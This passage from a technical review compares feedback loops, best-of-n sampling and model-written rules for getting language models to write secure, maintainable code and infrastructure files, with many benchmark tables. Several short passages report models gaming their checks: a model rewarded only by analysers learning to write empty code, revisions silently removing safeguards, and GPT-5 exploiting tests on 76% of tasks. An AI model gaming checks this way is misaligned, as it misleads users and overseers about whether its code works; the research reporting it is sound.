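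Kadam tested ten techniques on Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two Gemma 4 models, with up to 16 calls per task. The feedback loop used the same three analysers as the ranking rule. It returned up to three alerts at a time and accepted a revision only if the example tests passed and the number of alerts fell.

The table compares a single call with best-of-four and a loop of at most four calls. CWEval tests whether short programs work and are secure, while BaxBench tests web servers by attacking them as they run. HumanEval+ is an older set of programming problems. The recent contests took place after 1 July 2026, by which time all four models had finished training.

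| Measure | Opus 5.5: one call | Opus 5.5: best of four | Opus 5.5: loop | Gemma 4 31B: one call | Gemma 4 31B: best of four | Gemma 4 31B: loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability alerts per 1,000 lines | 21.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 | 26.5 | 19.2 | 10.2 |
| Programs with a security alert | 42.7% | 31.2% | 13.8% | 44.8% | 35.6% | 15.4% |
| Model judge's rating, out of 5 | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.53 | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.94 |
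| Working and secure, CWEval | 74.9% | 78.2% | 79.9% | 49.5% | 55.4% | 56.3% |
| Working and secure, BaxBench | 58.5% | 60.5% | 61.5% | 33.0% | 40.1% | 38.4% |
| Correct, HumanEval+ | 96.4% | 98.1% | 90.2% | 96.1% | 94.0% | 86.1% |
| Correct, recent contests | 69.8% | 68.0% | 72.2% | 27.7% | 29.1% | 28.5% |

On all four models, the share of programs with a security alert was 17 to 22 percentage points lower with the loop than with best-of-four. SonarQube counted these alerts, but its counts included reports from the analysers that had guided the loop. On CWEval and BaxBench, which use tests and attacks instead of alerts, the loop and best-of-four did not differ significantly on any model.

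Compared with a single call, the loop raised the share of working, secure programs on BaxBench by 5.4 points for Gemma 4 31B and 6.1 for the smaller Gemma model, both significant gains. Best-of-four raised the share by 7.1 and 6.9 points.

A small advantage for the loop is also possible. It scored 0.9 to 5.0 points above best-of-four on CWEval for all four models, although the margins of error were 5 to 9 points. On nine other current models, the difference ranged from −0.5 to +7.2 points. The loop also tended to use fewer calls, so the experiment doesn't show that best-of-n is the better choice for security.

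Claude Opus 5.5, which also judged readability and maintainability, rated the loop's code below best-of-four's for all four models, by 0.17 to 0.54 points. The loop's code still scored higher than a single call's for three of the four. GPT-6.1 Sol, the second judge, also preferred best-of-four for three models. Human raters preferred best-of-four by only 0.14 points, within the margin of error. The loop's large reduction in alerts therefore did not make its code more readable than best-of-four's, but it's less certain that the code was worse.

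Extra calls can easily make a technique look better than it is, as the prompting results show. With one call, an instruction to write good-quality code increased maintainability alerts on all four models, by 4.0 to 7.1 per 1,000 lines. With four calls and the ranking rule, the same instruction appeared to reduce alerts by 0.5 to 2.1 compared with a single uninstructed call. Best-of-four without the instruction reduced them by 6.0 to 8.2, so the improvement came from the ranking.

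With both Gemma models, however, best-of-n chose correct programs less often on HumanEval+ as n increased. A larger set of candidates is more likely to include a program that passes the example tests and has few alerts but fails a hidden test, and the ranking rule can select that program.

Model choice mattered more than the choice between these methods. With one call, Opus 5.5 wrote working, secure programs for 75% of CWEval tasks, while the three open models did so for 45% to 49%. The loop added 5 to 8 points. Across 13 current models, those that solved more contest problems also wrote more secure and maintainable code.

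### Lost correctness on HumanEval+

Compared with a single call, the loop lowered HumanEval+ scores by 9.9 points for Gemma 4 31B, 6.2 for Opus 5.5 and 5.1 for the smaller Gemma model, but raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 3.6. Every accepted revision had passed the example tests, so passing them was not enough to ensure correctness.

No technique changed correctness significantly on the recent contests. One possible explanation for the difference from HumanEval+ is that the models had seen the HumanEval+ problems in training, and a revision replaced a remembered solution with a worse one. Another is that a model scoring 96% can fall much further than it can rise. Kadam's data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and a loss of less than about six points on the contests could have gone undetected.

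Opus 5.5 also lost correctness on one newer benchmark, DeepSWE. Its 113 larger programming tasks were first released in July 2026, about a month after the model's training data ended. The model's score fell significantly, from 75.2% with a single run to 66.2% with the loop. The other three models showed no significant change. The losses are therefore not limited to older benchmarks, and a team using a loop should run its own tests on the final code.

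### Sixty-six techniques against best-of-n

Kadam also compared 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. Most were either the best-known methods or recent ones with the largest reported gains. They included PromSec and the loops from Blyth et al. and Dolcetti et al. Kadam could check 52 of the implementations against a result in the original paper, and 48 of them reproduced it to within 5%.

Of 66 techniques, each compared with best-of-n on its own main target, one did significantly better, 22 did significantly worse, and 43 showed no clear difference. About two would be expected to win by chance. The winner was CodeChain, which has a model reuse parts of its earlier programs. Its main target was maintainability, which Kadam measured with Pylint, so even this win was on a static analyser's score.

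Compared with a single call, 51 of the 66 techniques had improved every measure of their target. The scoring problem also affected the 29 security techniques. Compared with best-of-n, 23 of them triggered fewer alerts from a rule-based detector, but only six produced more working, secure programs on CWEval.

These results come from one mid-sized model and mostly short programming tasks, so they may not hold for coding agents in large repositories. Kadam equalized the number of calls rather than tokens, and the human raters were Kadam and coworkers. The experiment is still much fairer than comparing each method's published gain, because every technique was tested with the same model, tasks and baseline.

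### How far analysers overstate security

Kadam's review cites a finding that static analysers overstate security by 7 to 21 times. The finding comes from *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026), which tested PromSec and two methods that train models to write secure code, SVEN and SafeCoder. The percentages below are shares of all the programs the researchers requested, including some that the models failed to produce.

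| Method | No CodeQL alert | Passed functional and security tests | Did not run correctly | Ratio of the first two shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 46.0% | 11.4 |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 37.0% | 21.6 |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 60.0% | 7.4 |

A broken program lowers the share that passed the tests even if it contains no vulnerability, so the ratio doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities CodeQL missed. Among the programs that ran, 8% to 33% passed all the tests. If CodeQL cleared the programs that ran as often as those that didn't, counting only the programs that ran would lower the ratios to between 3 and 11. Some of the remaining gap would come from programs that ran but gave wrong answers.

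The paper also gives the share of programs that passed the tests and satisfied CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o. These shares are 7.0%, 10.2% and 15.5%, higher than those reported for passing the tests alone. Adding requirements cannot increase the number of programs that pass, so the two sets of figures are inconsistent. With the higher figures, the ratios would be between about 6 and 9.

The models were also old, including CodeLlama-7B and GPT-3.5, and much of their code did not work, so the multiple of 7 to 21 should not be applied to current models. The direction of the error is much better supported than its size. When Tessa and colleagues reversed the security advice in PromSec's prompts, the share of code without CodeQL alerts rose slightly, to 99.4%, while the share that passed all the tests fell to 3.1%.

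*Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) gives an extreme example. A model wrote a program that worked but contained a vulnerability. When CodeGuard+ constrained decoding to make the code more secure, the new program consisted of only an import and a function header. It passed every security test because it did nothing.

Some researchers still rely on analysers but describe the results more carefully. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) scores programs with 41 CodeQL rules and calls the result a proxy rather than a guarantee. It also reports a manual inspection of 40 programs and a second benchmark that adds SonarQube. Using two analysers reduces dependence on one tool's rules, but neither tool checks that the program works.

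The same caution applies to figures for how much generated code is insecure. In Alrashedy and colleagues' experiment, Bandit flagged more than twice as many of GPT-4's programs as CodeQL did. Kadam cites a test in which CodeQL detected only 27 of 120 confirmed Java vulnerabilities.

Security tests give firmer evidence, and they suggest that code from current models is often insecure. On SusVibes, a benchmark of tasks from real repositories, Kadam found that frontier models produced working but insecure code for about 40% of tasks.

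### Training a model on an analyser's feedback

Training a model on an analyser's feedback can let it produce better code in a single call later. In reinforcement learning, the model writes programs, a rule scores each one, and training makes high-scoring programs more likely. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced REAL, which rewards programs for satisfying analysers and passing tests. The analysers look for vulnerabilities and use mypy's type checks to measure maintainability. REAL doesn't need human-written reference solutions.

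The tests are an essential part of the reward. According to Kadam, the REAL study found that a model trained only on the quality score learned to write empty code or comments. Such a program gives the analyser nothing to flag, but it fails the tests, so a reward that includes them favours working code.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their vulnerability detectors use approximations and do not cover every type of weakness. Kadam adds that Yao and colleagues evaluated REAL with the same detectors that supplied its rewards. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from the model learning to write vulnerable code in forms the detectors do not flag.

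Kadam used reinforcement learning to train the two Gemma models with a similar combination of tests and analysers. Both the trained and the original models then used best-of-four, so the comparison measured only the effect of training. Training reduced maintainability alerts by 6.3 and 6.7 per 1,000 lines, and the share of programs with a security alert by 8.0 and 9.4 percentage points. It made no significant difference on the security benchmarks CWEval and BaxBench. Like the loop, training improved the analysers' scores far more clearly than it improved security.

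Unlike a loop, training does most of its computing once, so it could make sense for a team that will generate a lot of code and wants it to follow a fixed set of analyser rules. In the comparison of 66 techniques, three of the ten training methods beat best-of-two on every measure of their target, although Kadam did not test whether those differences were significant.

Kadam's review found similar problems outside training. Wadhwa and colleagues found that human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that passed CodeQL's checks. Chen, Bian and colleagues found that adding a static-analysis check to repeated revisions increased hidden security damage from 12.5% to 20.8%, because the rules did not detect when the model removed a safeguard.

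Models can also exploit tests instead of solving the task. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini built a benchmark to detect this, and GPT-5 did it on 76% of the benchmark's tasks. A reward that combines analysers with tests is harder to exploit than either alone, but measuring the result still requires tests or attacks that were not used in training.

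## Checking and repairing infrastructure and configuration files

With infrastructure as code, developers describe servers, networks and permissions in files, and a tool such as Terraform uses the files to create that infrastructure. These projects often have no test suite, so developers rely on a series of checks, each using more information than the one before. Models can often repair a file when a check identifies the fault. But a file can pass every general check and still describe the wrong infrastructure.

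### From syntax to deployment

This Terraform file describes a type of web server for AWS, Amazon's cloud service:

```hcl
variable "image" {}

resource "aws_launch_configuration" "web" {
  image_id      = var.image
  instance_type = "t2.micro"

  root_block_device {
    encrypted = false
  }
}
```

The image is the copy of an operating system that each new server starts from, and `root_block_device` is the server's disk. Terraform connects to AWS through a plug-in called a provider, whose schema lists every type of resource and the arguments each one accepts.

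| Check | What a pass establishes | Example of a fault that still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | the text is grammatical | a misspelt argument, such as `instance_typ` |
| Provider schema (`terraform validate`) | the resource types and arguments exist, and no required argument is missing | `image` has no value |
| Dependency plan (`terraform plan`) | Terraform can work out what to create and in what order | the disk is unencrypted |
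| Policy rules | the file breaks none of the rules | the image does not exist on AWS |
| Deployment (`terraform apply`) | AWS created the resources | the server is too small for its users |

Policy rules come mainly from scanners and from teams that write their own. Scanners such as Checkov and Trivy include general security rules, including one against unencrypted disks. Teams can use Open Policy Agent (OPA) to write rules in a language called Rego, for example to require that every resource has a label naming its owner.

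Other formats have their own schema validators. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses cfn-lint for AWS CloudFormation templates and kubeconform for Kubernetes files.

Deployment is the strongest of these checks, but it takes time and costs money. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that deploys first to an AWS emulator and then to temporary cloud accounts, and also checks the price. The caption of the main results table calls the system's own scores "placeholder values", so they are not usable evidence.

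### Valid files that break security rules

*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) measured how far generated files get through these checks. Seven models each wrote 510 files for 17 AWS tasks. Some prompts did not mention security, while the most detailed ones listed specific Checkov and Trivy rules. The table shows the three commercial models and the open model with the most valid files. The first two columns of figures cover all prompts, and the last two cover valid files from the most detailed prompts.

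| Model | Valid | Valid files with a working plan | No Checkov alert | No Trivy alert of medium severity or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.4% | 88.5% | 23.1% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 75.6% | 1.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 73.1% | 1.4% | 16.4% |
| WizardCoder-33B | 77.8% | 81.6% | 0% | 0.8% |

WizardCoder wrote valid files almost as often as Claude, but none of WizardCoder's valid files passed Checkov. Without security advice in the prompt, none of Claude's valid files passed Checkov either, and only 4 of 134 passed Trivy.

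However, a file fails Checkov if it triggers a single alert, and it may still be secure enough for its purpose. The two most common alerts were about storage buckets without event notifications and buckets without a copy in another region, and many projects need neither. Most of the plan failures may not be real faults either, because in 346 of 413 cases a variable had no value, and teams often supply such values separately.

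Vargas and colleagues then gave each model the scanners' raw output and asked for one revision of every file with an alert. Their percentages before and after revision cover different sets of files, so the next table converts them to counts. These counts rely on the assumption that files without alerts did not change.

| Model | Valid: before, after | Passed Checkov: before, after | Passed Trivy: before, after |
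|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 410, 381 | 35, 107 | 233, 207 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 401, 343 | 2, 36 | 172, 135 |
| GPT-5.4 | 435, 357 | 2, 12 | 77, 220 |
| WizardCoder-33B | 397, 171 | 0, 0 | 2, 72 |

The revisions removed many alerts, but they also seem to have broken many valid files, including more than half of WizardCoder's. Vargas and colleagues instead attribute the lower Trivy results for Claude and Gemini to the omission of files that had already passed both scanners from the revised set. But only two of Gemini's files had passed Checkov, so this cannot account for the 60 missing from its revised set. Most of those probably failed validation after the revision. A loop that kept the original file when the revised one failed validation would avoid this loss. The experiment also had no control in which the models revised their files without the scanners' output, so some of the improvement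 may come from the second attempt itself.

### Retries and missing information

In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) recorded which check stopped each file. The study used IaC-Eval v2, a set of 186 AWS tasks in which every file goes through `terraform validate`, `terraform plan` and an OPA policy written for that task. It compared seven strategies: a plain prompt, three ways of supplying documentation, two ways of optimising the prompt, and refinement, in which the model receives the errors and can retry up to three times.

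| Model and strategy | Passed all checks | Failed schema | Failed plan | Failed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, plain prompt | 14.0% | 144 | 7 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, looking up documentation | 45.7% | 66 | 14 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, refinement | 62.9% | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 41.4% | 76 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o, looking up documentation | 70.4% | 27 | 19 | 9 |
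| GPT-4o, refinement | 84.4% | 8 | 7 | 14 |

Documentation accounts for about two thirds of each model's total gain, and retries account for the rest. Using a stronger model can also provide much of this gain. GPT-5.4 passed 62.4% of tasks with a plain prompt, about the same as Qwen with refinement.

GPT-4o's policy failures rose from 9 to 14 with refinement because more files reached the policy check. A loop that fixes schema errors can therefore appear to create policy problems that already existed.

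GPT-4o solved 83% of the tasks within two attempts and used up all four attempts on 16%, so a third or fourth attempt almost never helped. This is probably because a retry only works if the error message gives the model the information it needs. When a file contains an invented argument, Terraform reports that the argument "is not expected here", but doesn't give the correct name. The model can fix the file immediately if it knows the right name, but otherwise it can only guess again. Invented arguments caused 27 of Qwen's 69 remaining failures, but only 2 of GPT-4o's 29. GPT-4o more often lacked information that no model could have known. Some tasks needed a zip file that was missing from the test environment, and others had policies that the model could not see. The pattern is less clear for Qwen, which gained more from its later attempts.

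To test the effect of hidden policies, Jouini added the policy text to GPT-4o's prompt. This resolved 11 of the model's 14 policy failures. In those 11 tasks, the policy required a particular label for a resource, such as `example` for a storage bucket, that was not in the task description. Terraform uses these labels only to refer to resources within its own files, so a bucket with another label would work just as well. The other three failures came from mistakes in the benchmark, such as rules that contradicted each other.

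The result is good evidence that a model can't reliably meet a requirement it hasn't been given, and a team can easily include its policies in the prompt. But it is weak evidence of how well models follow real security policies, because the missing information was mostly an arbitrary name.

Error messages can also improve the first attempt. In one of the prompt-optimising strategies, GPT-5.4 analysed the errors from 80 attempts and rewrote Qwen's instructions to include details such as the permitted length of a password. The new instructions raised Qwen's success rate without retries from 45.7% to 53.2%.

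### Repairing an unencrypted disk

Chauhan (2026), in *IaC-Guard-V*, tested whether models can repair existing files after a Checkov alert. In simplified form, one of the files contained this launch configuration:

```hcl
resource "aws_launch_configuration" "shop" {
  associate_public_ip_address = true
  instance_type               = "t2.micro"
  image_id                    = var.image
}
```

Checkov reported that the server's disk was not encrypted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded by changing `associate_public_ip_address` to `false`, which left the disk unencrypted. A hurried reviewer might still accept the change, because taking a server off the public internet looks like a security improvement.

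IaC-Guard-V accepts a repair only if it passes three gates:

1. Checkov can parse the repaired file.
2. The rule that raised the original alert no longer raises one anywhere in the file.
3. No other rule raises an alert that it did not raise before.

The first repair passed the first gate but failed the second. The harness returned the failed repair to the model with Checkov's new output, and the second attempt added the missing setting:

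```hcl
  root_block_device {
    encrypted = true
  }
```

The experiment used 50 Terraform files and 20 Kubernetes files, each with a different Checkov rule to satisfy. The plain prompt was a request to fix the security problem, without identifying it. The structured prompt named the rule and the affected resource, and required the answer in JSON. The loop began with the structured prompt and allowed two retries. The table shows the share of repairs that passed all three gates.

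| Model | Terraform: plain prompt | Terraform: structured prompt | Terraform: loop | Kubernetes: plain prompt | Kubernetes: loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% | 45% | 100% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the first retry. Opus repaired 17 Terraform files on its first attempt, 28 on its second and one on its third. Across all 70 files, Maverick, a cheaper model, had a higher success rate with the loop than Opus had with a plain prompt. Maverick with the loop cost about $0.002 per successful repair, compared with $0.029 for Opus with a plain prompt.

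Naming the rule made the Terraform results worse. Chauhan suggests that the JSON format caused errors, and that the models concentrated on the named resource and missed others with the same fault. The files come from Checkov's test suite, where one file often contains several faulty resources, and the second gate checks all of them. Some rejected repairs may therefore have fixed the resource named in the prompt. Part of the loop's gain could come from telling the model that the rule still failed elsewhere in the file.

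Repair rates also varied by type of fault. With the loop, the three models together repaired 97% of missing-encryption faults, which usually need one new setting, but only 47% of insecure defaults.

The gates leave some gaps. Checkov both guides and evaluates the repairs, and using the same tool for both can exaggerate the benefit, as it did in experiments on ordinary code. The first gate checks only syntax, so an argument that the provider doesn't recognise could get through. A model could also pass by deleting the faulty resource, and IaC-Guard-V measures the size of each change but does not limit it. Adding `terraform validate` and a check for deleted resources would close the most obvious gaps.

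### Mistakes that general rules cannot detect

A general rule can't determine whether a file describes the infrastructure that someone requested. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) uses unit tests to check this for 100 changes to projects that use the AWS Cloud Development Kit (CDK). Developers write these projects in an ordinary programming language, and the CDK turns the program into a CloudFormation template. The unit tests inspect the template without deploying it.

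One task requires a permission to use AI models in Oregon. A permission for the same models in Virginia would be just as valid and narrow, so a schema validator would accept it and a security scanner would probably not flag it. Only a check that specifies Oregon, by name or by AWS code, can detect the mistake.

Across the 20 models tested, 40% to 85% of errors were in syntax or in the use of CDK properties. Another 5% to 30% were logical errors, where the code was valid but did not meet the requirements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best single-attempt result, 34%. These models are from spring 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

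The study also helps judge feedback because it includes both repairs and independent second attempts. Brief feedback consisted of basic error messages and the number of failed tests, while full feedback included the complete test output.

| Model | One attempt | Either of two independent attempts | Second attempt with brief feedback | Second attempt with full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 36% | 44% | 64% |
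| DeepSeek R1 | 24% | 33% | 40% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 38% | 41% | 40% |

Full feedback helped Claude far more than another independent attempt did. But Tarasova and colleagues warn that the test output often contained the exact value needed to pass, so a model could copy the answer without understanding the problem. Brief feedback is probably closer to what a developer's tools would provide. Its advantage over a fresh attempt was only 3 to 8 percentage points, a difference that is uncertain with 100 tasks.

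*IaC Generation with LLMs* (Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues, 2025) classified GPT-4o's mistakes on 458 Terraform tasks. The model's files failed the technical checks on 288 of them. Of the 774 errors in those files, 94.5% were schema violations, most often the use of an argument that was not allowed. Static checks are well suited to finding such errors.

The other 170 files passed the technical checks, but 46 of them did not do what the task required. The researchers classified 42 of these mistakes:

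| Mistake | Cases |
|---|---|
| A resource that did not suit the request | 14 |
| A necessary resource missing | 12 |
| An outdated resource | 10 |
| The right resources with the wrong settings | 6 |

A general rule could flag the outdated resources, but the other 32 mistakes depend on the request. The experiment also detected these with static rules, which were written in Rego for each task. Static analysis can therefore check whether the output meets a request once someone has expressed the request as rules, but those rules are difficult to write. Nekrasov and colleagues had to correct the rules for 117 of the 458 tasks, which contained errors or rejected legitimate solutions.

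Better documentation raised the share of files that passed the technical checks from 37.1% to 75.3%, and the share that also met the request from 27.1% to 62.6%. The gap between the two grew from 10 to nearly 13 percentage points.

Successful deployment doesn't guarantee security either. According to Chauhan, the feedback system IaCGen got 54.6% to 91.6% of its CloudFormation templates to deploy within ten rounds, depending on the model. Vargas and colleagues cite a security pass rate of only 8.4% from the same study, even after several rounds of feedback.

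### Comparing models with infrastructure scanners

Most of these experiments use scanners to check a model's files, so they don't show whether the model would review files better than the scanner. *GENSIAC* (Li, Grella and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a direct comparison by testing how well models find nine types of weakness in infrastructure scripts, such as passwords written into the file and downloads without an integrity check.

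GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.59 when reviewing existing scripts, and CodeLlama 0.30. Further training on examples of these weaknesses raised CodeLlama's score to 0.86. The original models are from 2023, so the improvement is better evidence that specialised training helps than of what current models can do.

The test cannot rank the models against a scanner because GLITCH, a static analyser for infrastructure scripts, selected the weaknesses and would therefore have perfect recall. Its precision may be much lower. In one example, it treated the number 000000000 as the address `0.0.0.0`. The researchers removed its false positives by hand, and the sample fell from 270 scripts to 148, although some scripts may have dropped out for other reasons.

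The models also reported types of weakness that GLITCH does not look for, and the paper presents several of these as discoveries. At least one explanation is wrong. CodeLlama reported that the file permission `0755` lets any user write to a directory, but only the owner can. Extra reports from a model need the same manual check as a scanner's alerts.

### Kubernetes files and build workflows

Kubernetes is a system for running applications in containers, and its configuration files have a detailed public schema. In *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*, Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied (2026) asked six models to repair 10,000 of these files, which contained 13,495 misconfigurations. A repair succeeded if the file satisfied the schema and none of three scanners raised an alert.

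Naming the type of misconfiguration in the prompt made the largest difference, raising GPT-5.4's success rate from 44.4% with the file alone to 89.9%. Adding a description of the problem raised the rate slightly, to 90.6%. It rose to 98.6% with the further addition of Kubecurity, a program that repairs schema errors by fixed rules before and after the model runs. Even Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, reached 97.0% with this help.

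Kubecurity corrects indentation, converts values to the right type, adds default values for missing fields and removes invalid sections. The first two repairs are usually harmless. But a default value may not suit the application, and removing an invalid section may delete a setting that the user misspelt. Ghorab and colleagues did not deploy the repaired files, and they acknowledge that passing these checks does not guarantee that an application will behave as before.

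They also report that Kubecurity greatly reduced the number of new misconfigurations, from 392 to 79 for GPT-5.4. That comparison is less reliable because, for five of the six models, the number of new misconfigurations is exactly the same whether the model was given only the file or a full description of the problem. This is very unlikely to happen by chance, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

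Build workflows are files that tell a service such as GitHub Actions how to test and release a program. Two systems from late 2026 provide only limited evidence about repairing them. *DynaCI* (2026) generates a workflow using information from an actual run, then checks it with actionlint, a static analyser for GitHub Actions, and returns any errors to the model for up to five rounds. Actionlint can check whether the workflow is well formed, but not whether it releases the right version of the program.

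*GHA-SmellFix* (2026) uses agents to find and repair poor practices in existing workflows. Dividing the work into separate steps mainly gave better control over whether the agent attempted a repair, and did not always produce better repairs. This control matters because an unnecessary change to a working file can alter how a program is built or released.

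## Having a model write rules for the analyser

A model can write rules once to give the analyser knowledge it lacks, such as which library functions are dangerous. The analyser then applies those rules consistently to the whole codebase, whereas triage, model review and feedback loops need a model for every new alert or program. Models can write working rules, especially with feedback from a compiler and tests, but many of these rules are too narrow or too broad.

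### How IRIS labels library functions

A taint query can't report a path that starts or ends at a function missing from its lists. Li, Dutta and Naik (2024), in *IRIS*, had a model write the lists separately for each project. One of their examples comes from cron-utils, a Java library for schedules. In simplified form, the code does this:

```java
public boolean isValid(String value, ConstraintValidatorContext context) {
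    try {
        cronParser.parse(value).validate();
        return true;
    } catch (IllegalArgumentException e) {
        // The error message repeats the text of value
        context.buildConstraintViolationWithTemplate(e.getMessage())
               .addConstraintViolation();
        return false;
    }
}
```

The method with the long name evaluates any expressions in the message. An attacker can therefore put a command in `value` and make the server run it. CodeQL's lists cover more than 360 Java library modules but lacked the entries needed to find this flaw. IRIS finds it in four steps:

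1. CodeQL lists the library methods that the project calls, along with parameters of the project's own public methods that might receive outside input.
2. The model reads these in batches and labels the sources and sinks for one class of vulnerability. Here it labels `value` as a source and the argument of `buildConstraintViolationWithTemplate` as a sink.
3. A program turns the labels into CodeQL code, and CodeQL searches for paths from the sources to the sinks.
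4. The model reads the code around both ends of each path, with a summary of the steps between them, and dismisses the paths it considers harmless.

With the new labels, CodeQL reported eight paths in cron-utils. The model dismissed five and kept the real one.

IRIS with GPT-4 found 55 of 120 known vulnerabilities in Java projects that averaged 300,000 lines, while CodeQL with its own lists found 27. Average precision was about 15% for IRIS and 10% for CodeQL. Both precision figures are probably too low, because every path outside the known vulnerability was counted as false. The researchers examined 50 of IRIS's alerts and judged 27 to be potentially exploitable.

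The improvement depended on using GPT-4's labels for both sources and sinks. The analysis found 36 vulnerabilities with GPT-4's sources and CodeQL's sinks, and 24 with CodeQL's sources and GPT-4's sinks. GPT-4's labels replaced CodeQL's lists, so combining the two might find more.

### IRIS against coding agents

In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reran IRIS on 105 vulnerabilities from the same Java benchmark and also tested two coding agents. The table gives their totals for four classes of vulnerability.

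| Checker | Vulnerabilities found, of 105 | Reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 17 | 211 | 8% |
| IRIS with GPT-4 | 43 | 801 | 5% |
| IRIS with GPT-5.4 | 33 | 443 | 7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 60 | 117 | 51% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 82 | 275 | 30% |

IRIS still found more vulnerabilities than CodeQL, but the agents found far more than IRIS, with fewer false positives. A newer model did not help IRIS find more, which suggests that its fixed steps limit what the model can contribute. The agents may have an unfair advantage, because these vulnerabilities are public and could be in their training data.

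On 12 current Java projects, IRIS with GPT-4 raised 2,789 alerts, and about 98% of the sampled alerts were false positives. Codex judged most of the sample, but a manual check of 621 judgements from the whole study found 94% of them correct.

A separate experiment measured how much accurate lists help in finding memory leaks, where code reserves memory and never releases it. It used 50 leaks from C and C++ programs. Large programs often have their own functions for reserving memory, such as `nlmsg_new` in Linux, which a general rule may not cover. When the researchers supplied correct lists of each project's functions, CodeQL found 28 leaks instead of 3. Claude Code improved from 40 to 48, and Codex from 34 to 45.

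People supplied these lists, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could write them. Even with correct lists, CodeQL missed 22 leaks, often because its queries did not handle memory that a larger object owned. *ARQ* (2026) describes a similar limit in IRIS's method of labelling sources and sinks. The labels do not capture when memory is released or whether two pointers refer to the same place, and many flaws in C and C++ depend on one of these.

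### Type checking with descriptions in words

Wang and colleagues treat a vulnerability as a type error. Their system, PySEType, rejects a "file path from user" where a function needs a safe path.

PySEType's types are descriptions in ordinary language, which a model writes and checks. PySEType uses the conventional type checker pytype only to work out which code can run and in what order. It then follows that order from each point where a web request enters the program. After an assignment, function call or loop, the model describes what the resulting value means. Where two branches meet, it combines their descriptions.

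At each call to an outside library, PySEType has the model go through a short checklist. For path traversal, the checklist covers whether the function accesses a path, whether an outsider supplied part of that path, and whether the function itself makes the path safe. These checks let PySEType detect the `to_markdown` flaw that CodeQL and Bandit miss.

Wang and colleagues chose this design because it gives the model one small question at a time, usually about 200 tokens, while pytype ensures that the system examines all the code it can reach. They rejected model-written rules partly because of a reported F1 of 0.18. That figure appears to be IRIS's average, which was more than twice CodeQL's 0.08 in the same test, so it is a weak argument against having models help with rules.

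PySEType used Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model. On 80 known Python vulnerabilities and their repaired versions, it had 87% recall and 87% precision. Bandit had 84% recall and 75% precision, and CodeQL had 39% recall and 67% precision. PySEType also found seven of nine vulnerabilities published after the model's training data ended, while Bandit found three and CodeQL two.

PySEType made 33 reports across 103 popular open-source projects. Fifteen were new vulnerabilities, nine of which developers have confirmed, and two more were minor. CodeQL also detected nine of the 15.

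PySEType is less consistent than a fixed rule because the model classifies each call separately. One application had five similar SQL injections, and PySEType missed one because the model classified `db.query` as harmless in that call. In IRIS, one label for that function would have applied to all five calls.

### Writing a complete rule

A model can also write the logic that decides when to raise an alert. *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns* (2025) describes MoCQ, in which a model writes complete CodeQL queries. These did better than CodeQL's built-in queries, whether the sources and sinks came from CodeQL or IRIS. According to *Less Is More* (2026), MoCQ gives the model only part of the CodeQL language, because the full specification overwhelmed it. The same paper reports that QLCoder, an agent that writes CodeQL queries, succeeded in 53.4% of cases,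 and that all its queries compiled. Its results got worse when it could compile and run queries without limit.

Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks*, tested whether language models can write a working rule from a description alone. Android Lint is the standard static analyser for Android apps, and each of its rules is a small program called a check. The researchers gave four models descriptions of 113 existing checks and used the original checks' tests to determine whether the new ones worked.

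One description warns against giving Java's `SecureRandom` a fixed starting value, which makes its numbers predictable. A working check has to find calls to `setSeed`, confirm they belong to `SecureRandom`, and determine whether the value is a constant. It also has to use Lint's own functions correctly.

Given only the description, the models passed the tests in 13% to 34% of single attempts, depending on the model. For all four models, most of the failed attempts did not compile, often because the code used Lint functions that do not exist. The researchers then gave the models compiler errors and messages from failed tests, but not the tests themselves. Every method in the table could use up to five calls.

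| Model | Any of five separate attempts, best prompt | One attempt and up to four repairs | Repairs with Lint documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 37% | 50% | 57% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 49% | 50% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 66% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65% | 81% | 85% |

Feedback helped three of the models much more than extra, separate attempts did, although those attempts also used a higher temperature. Documentation mainly helped the code compile. It did not significantly improve the share of compiled checks that passed, which depended more on the model.

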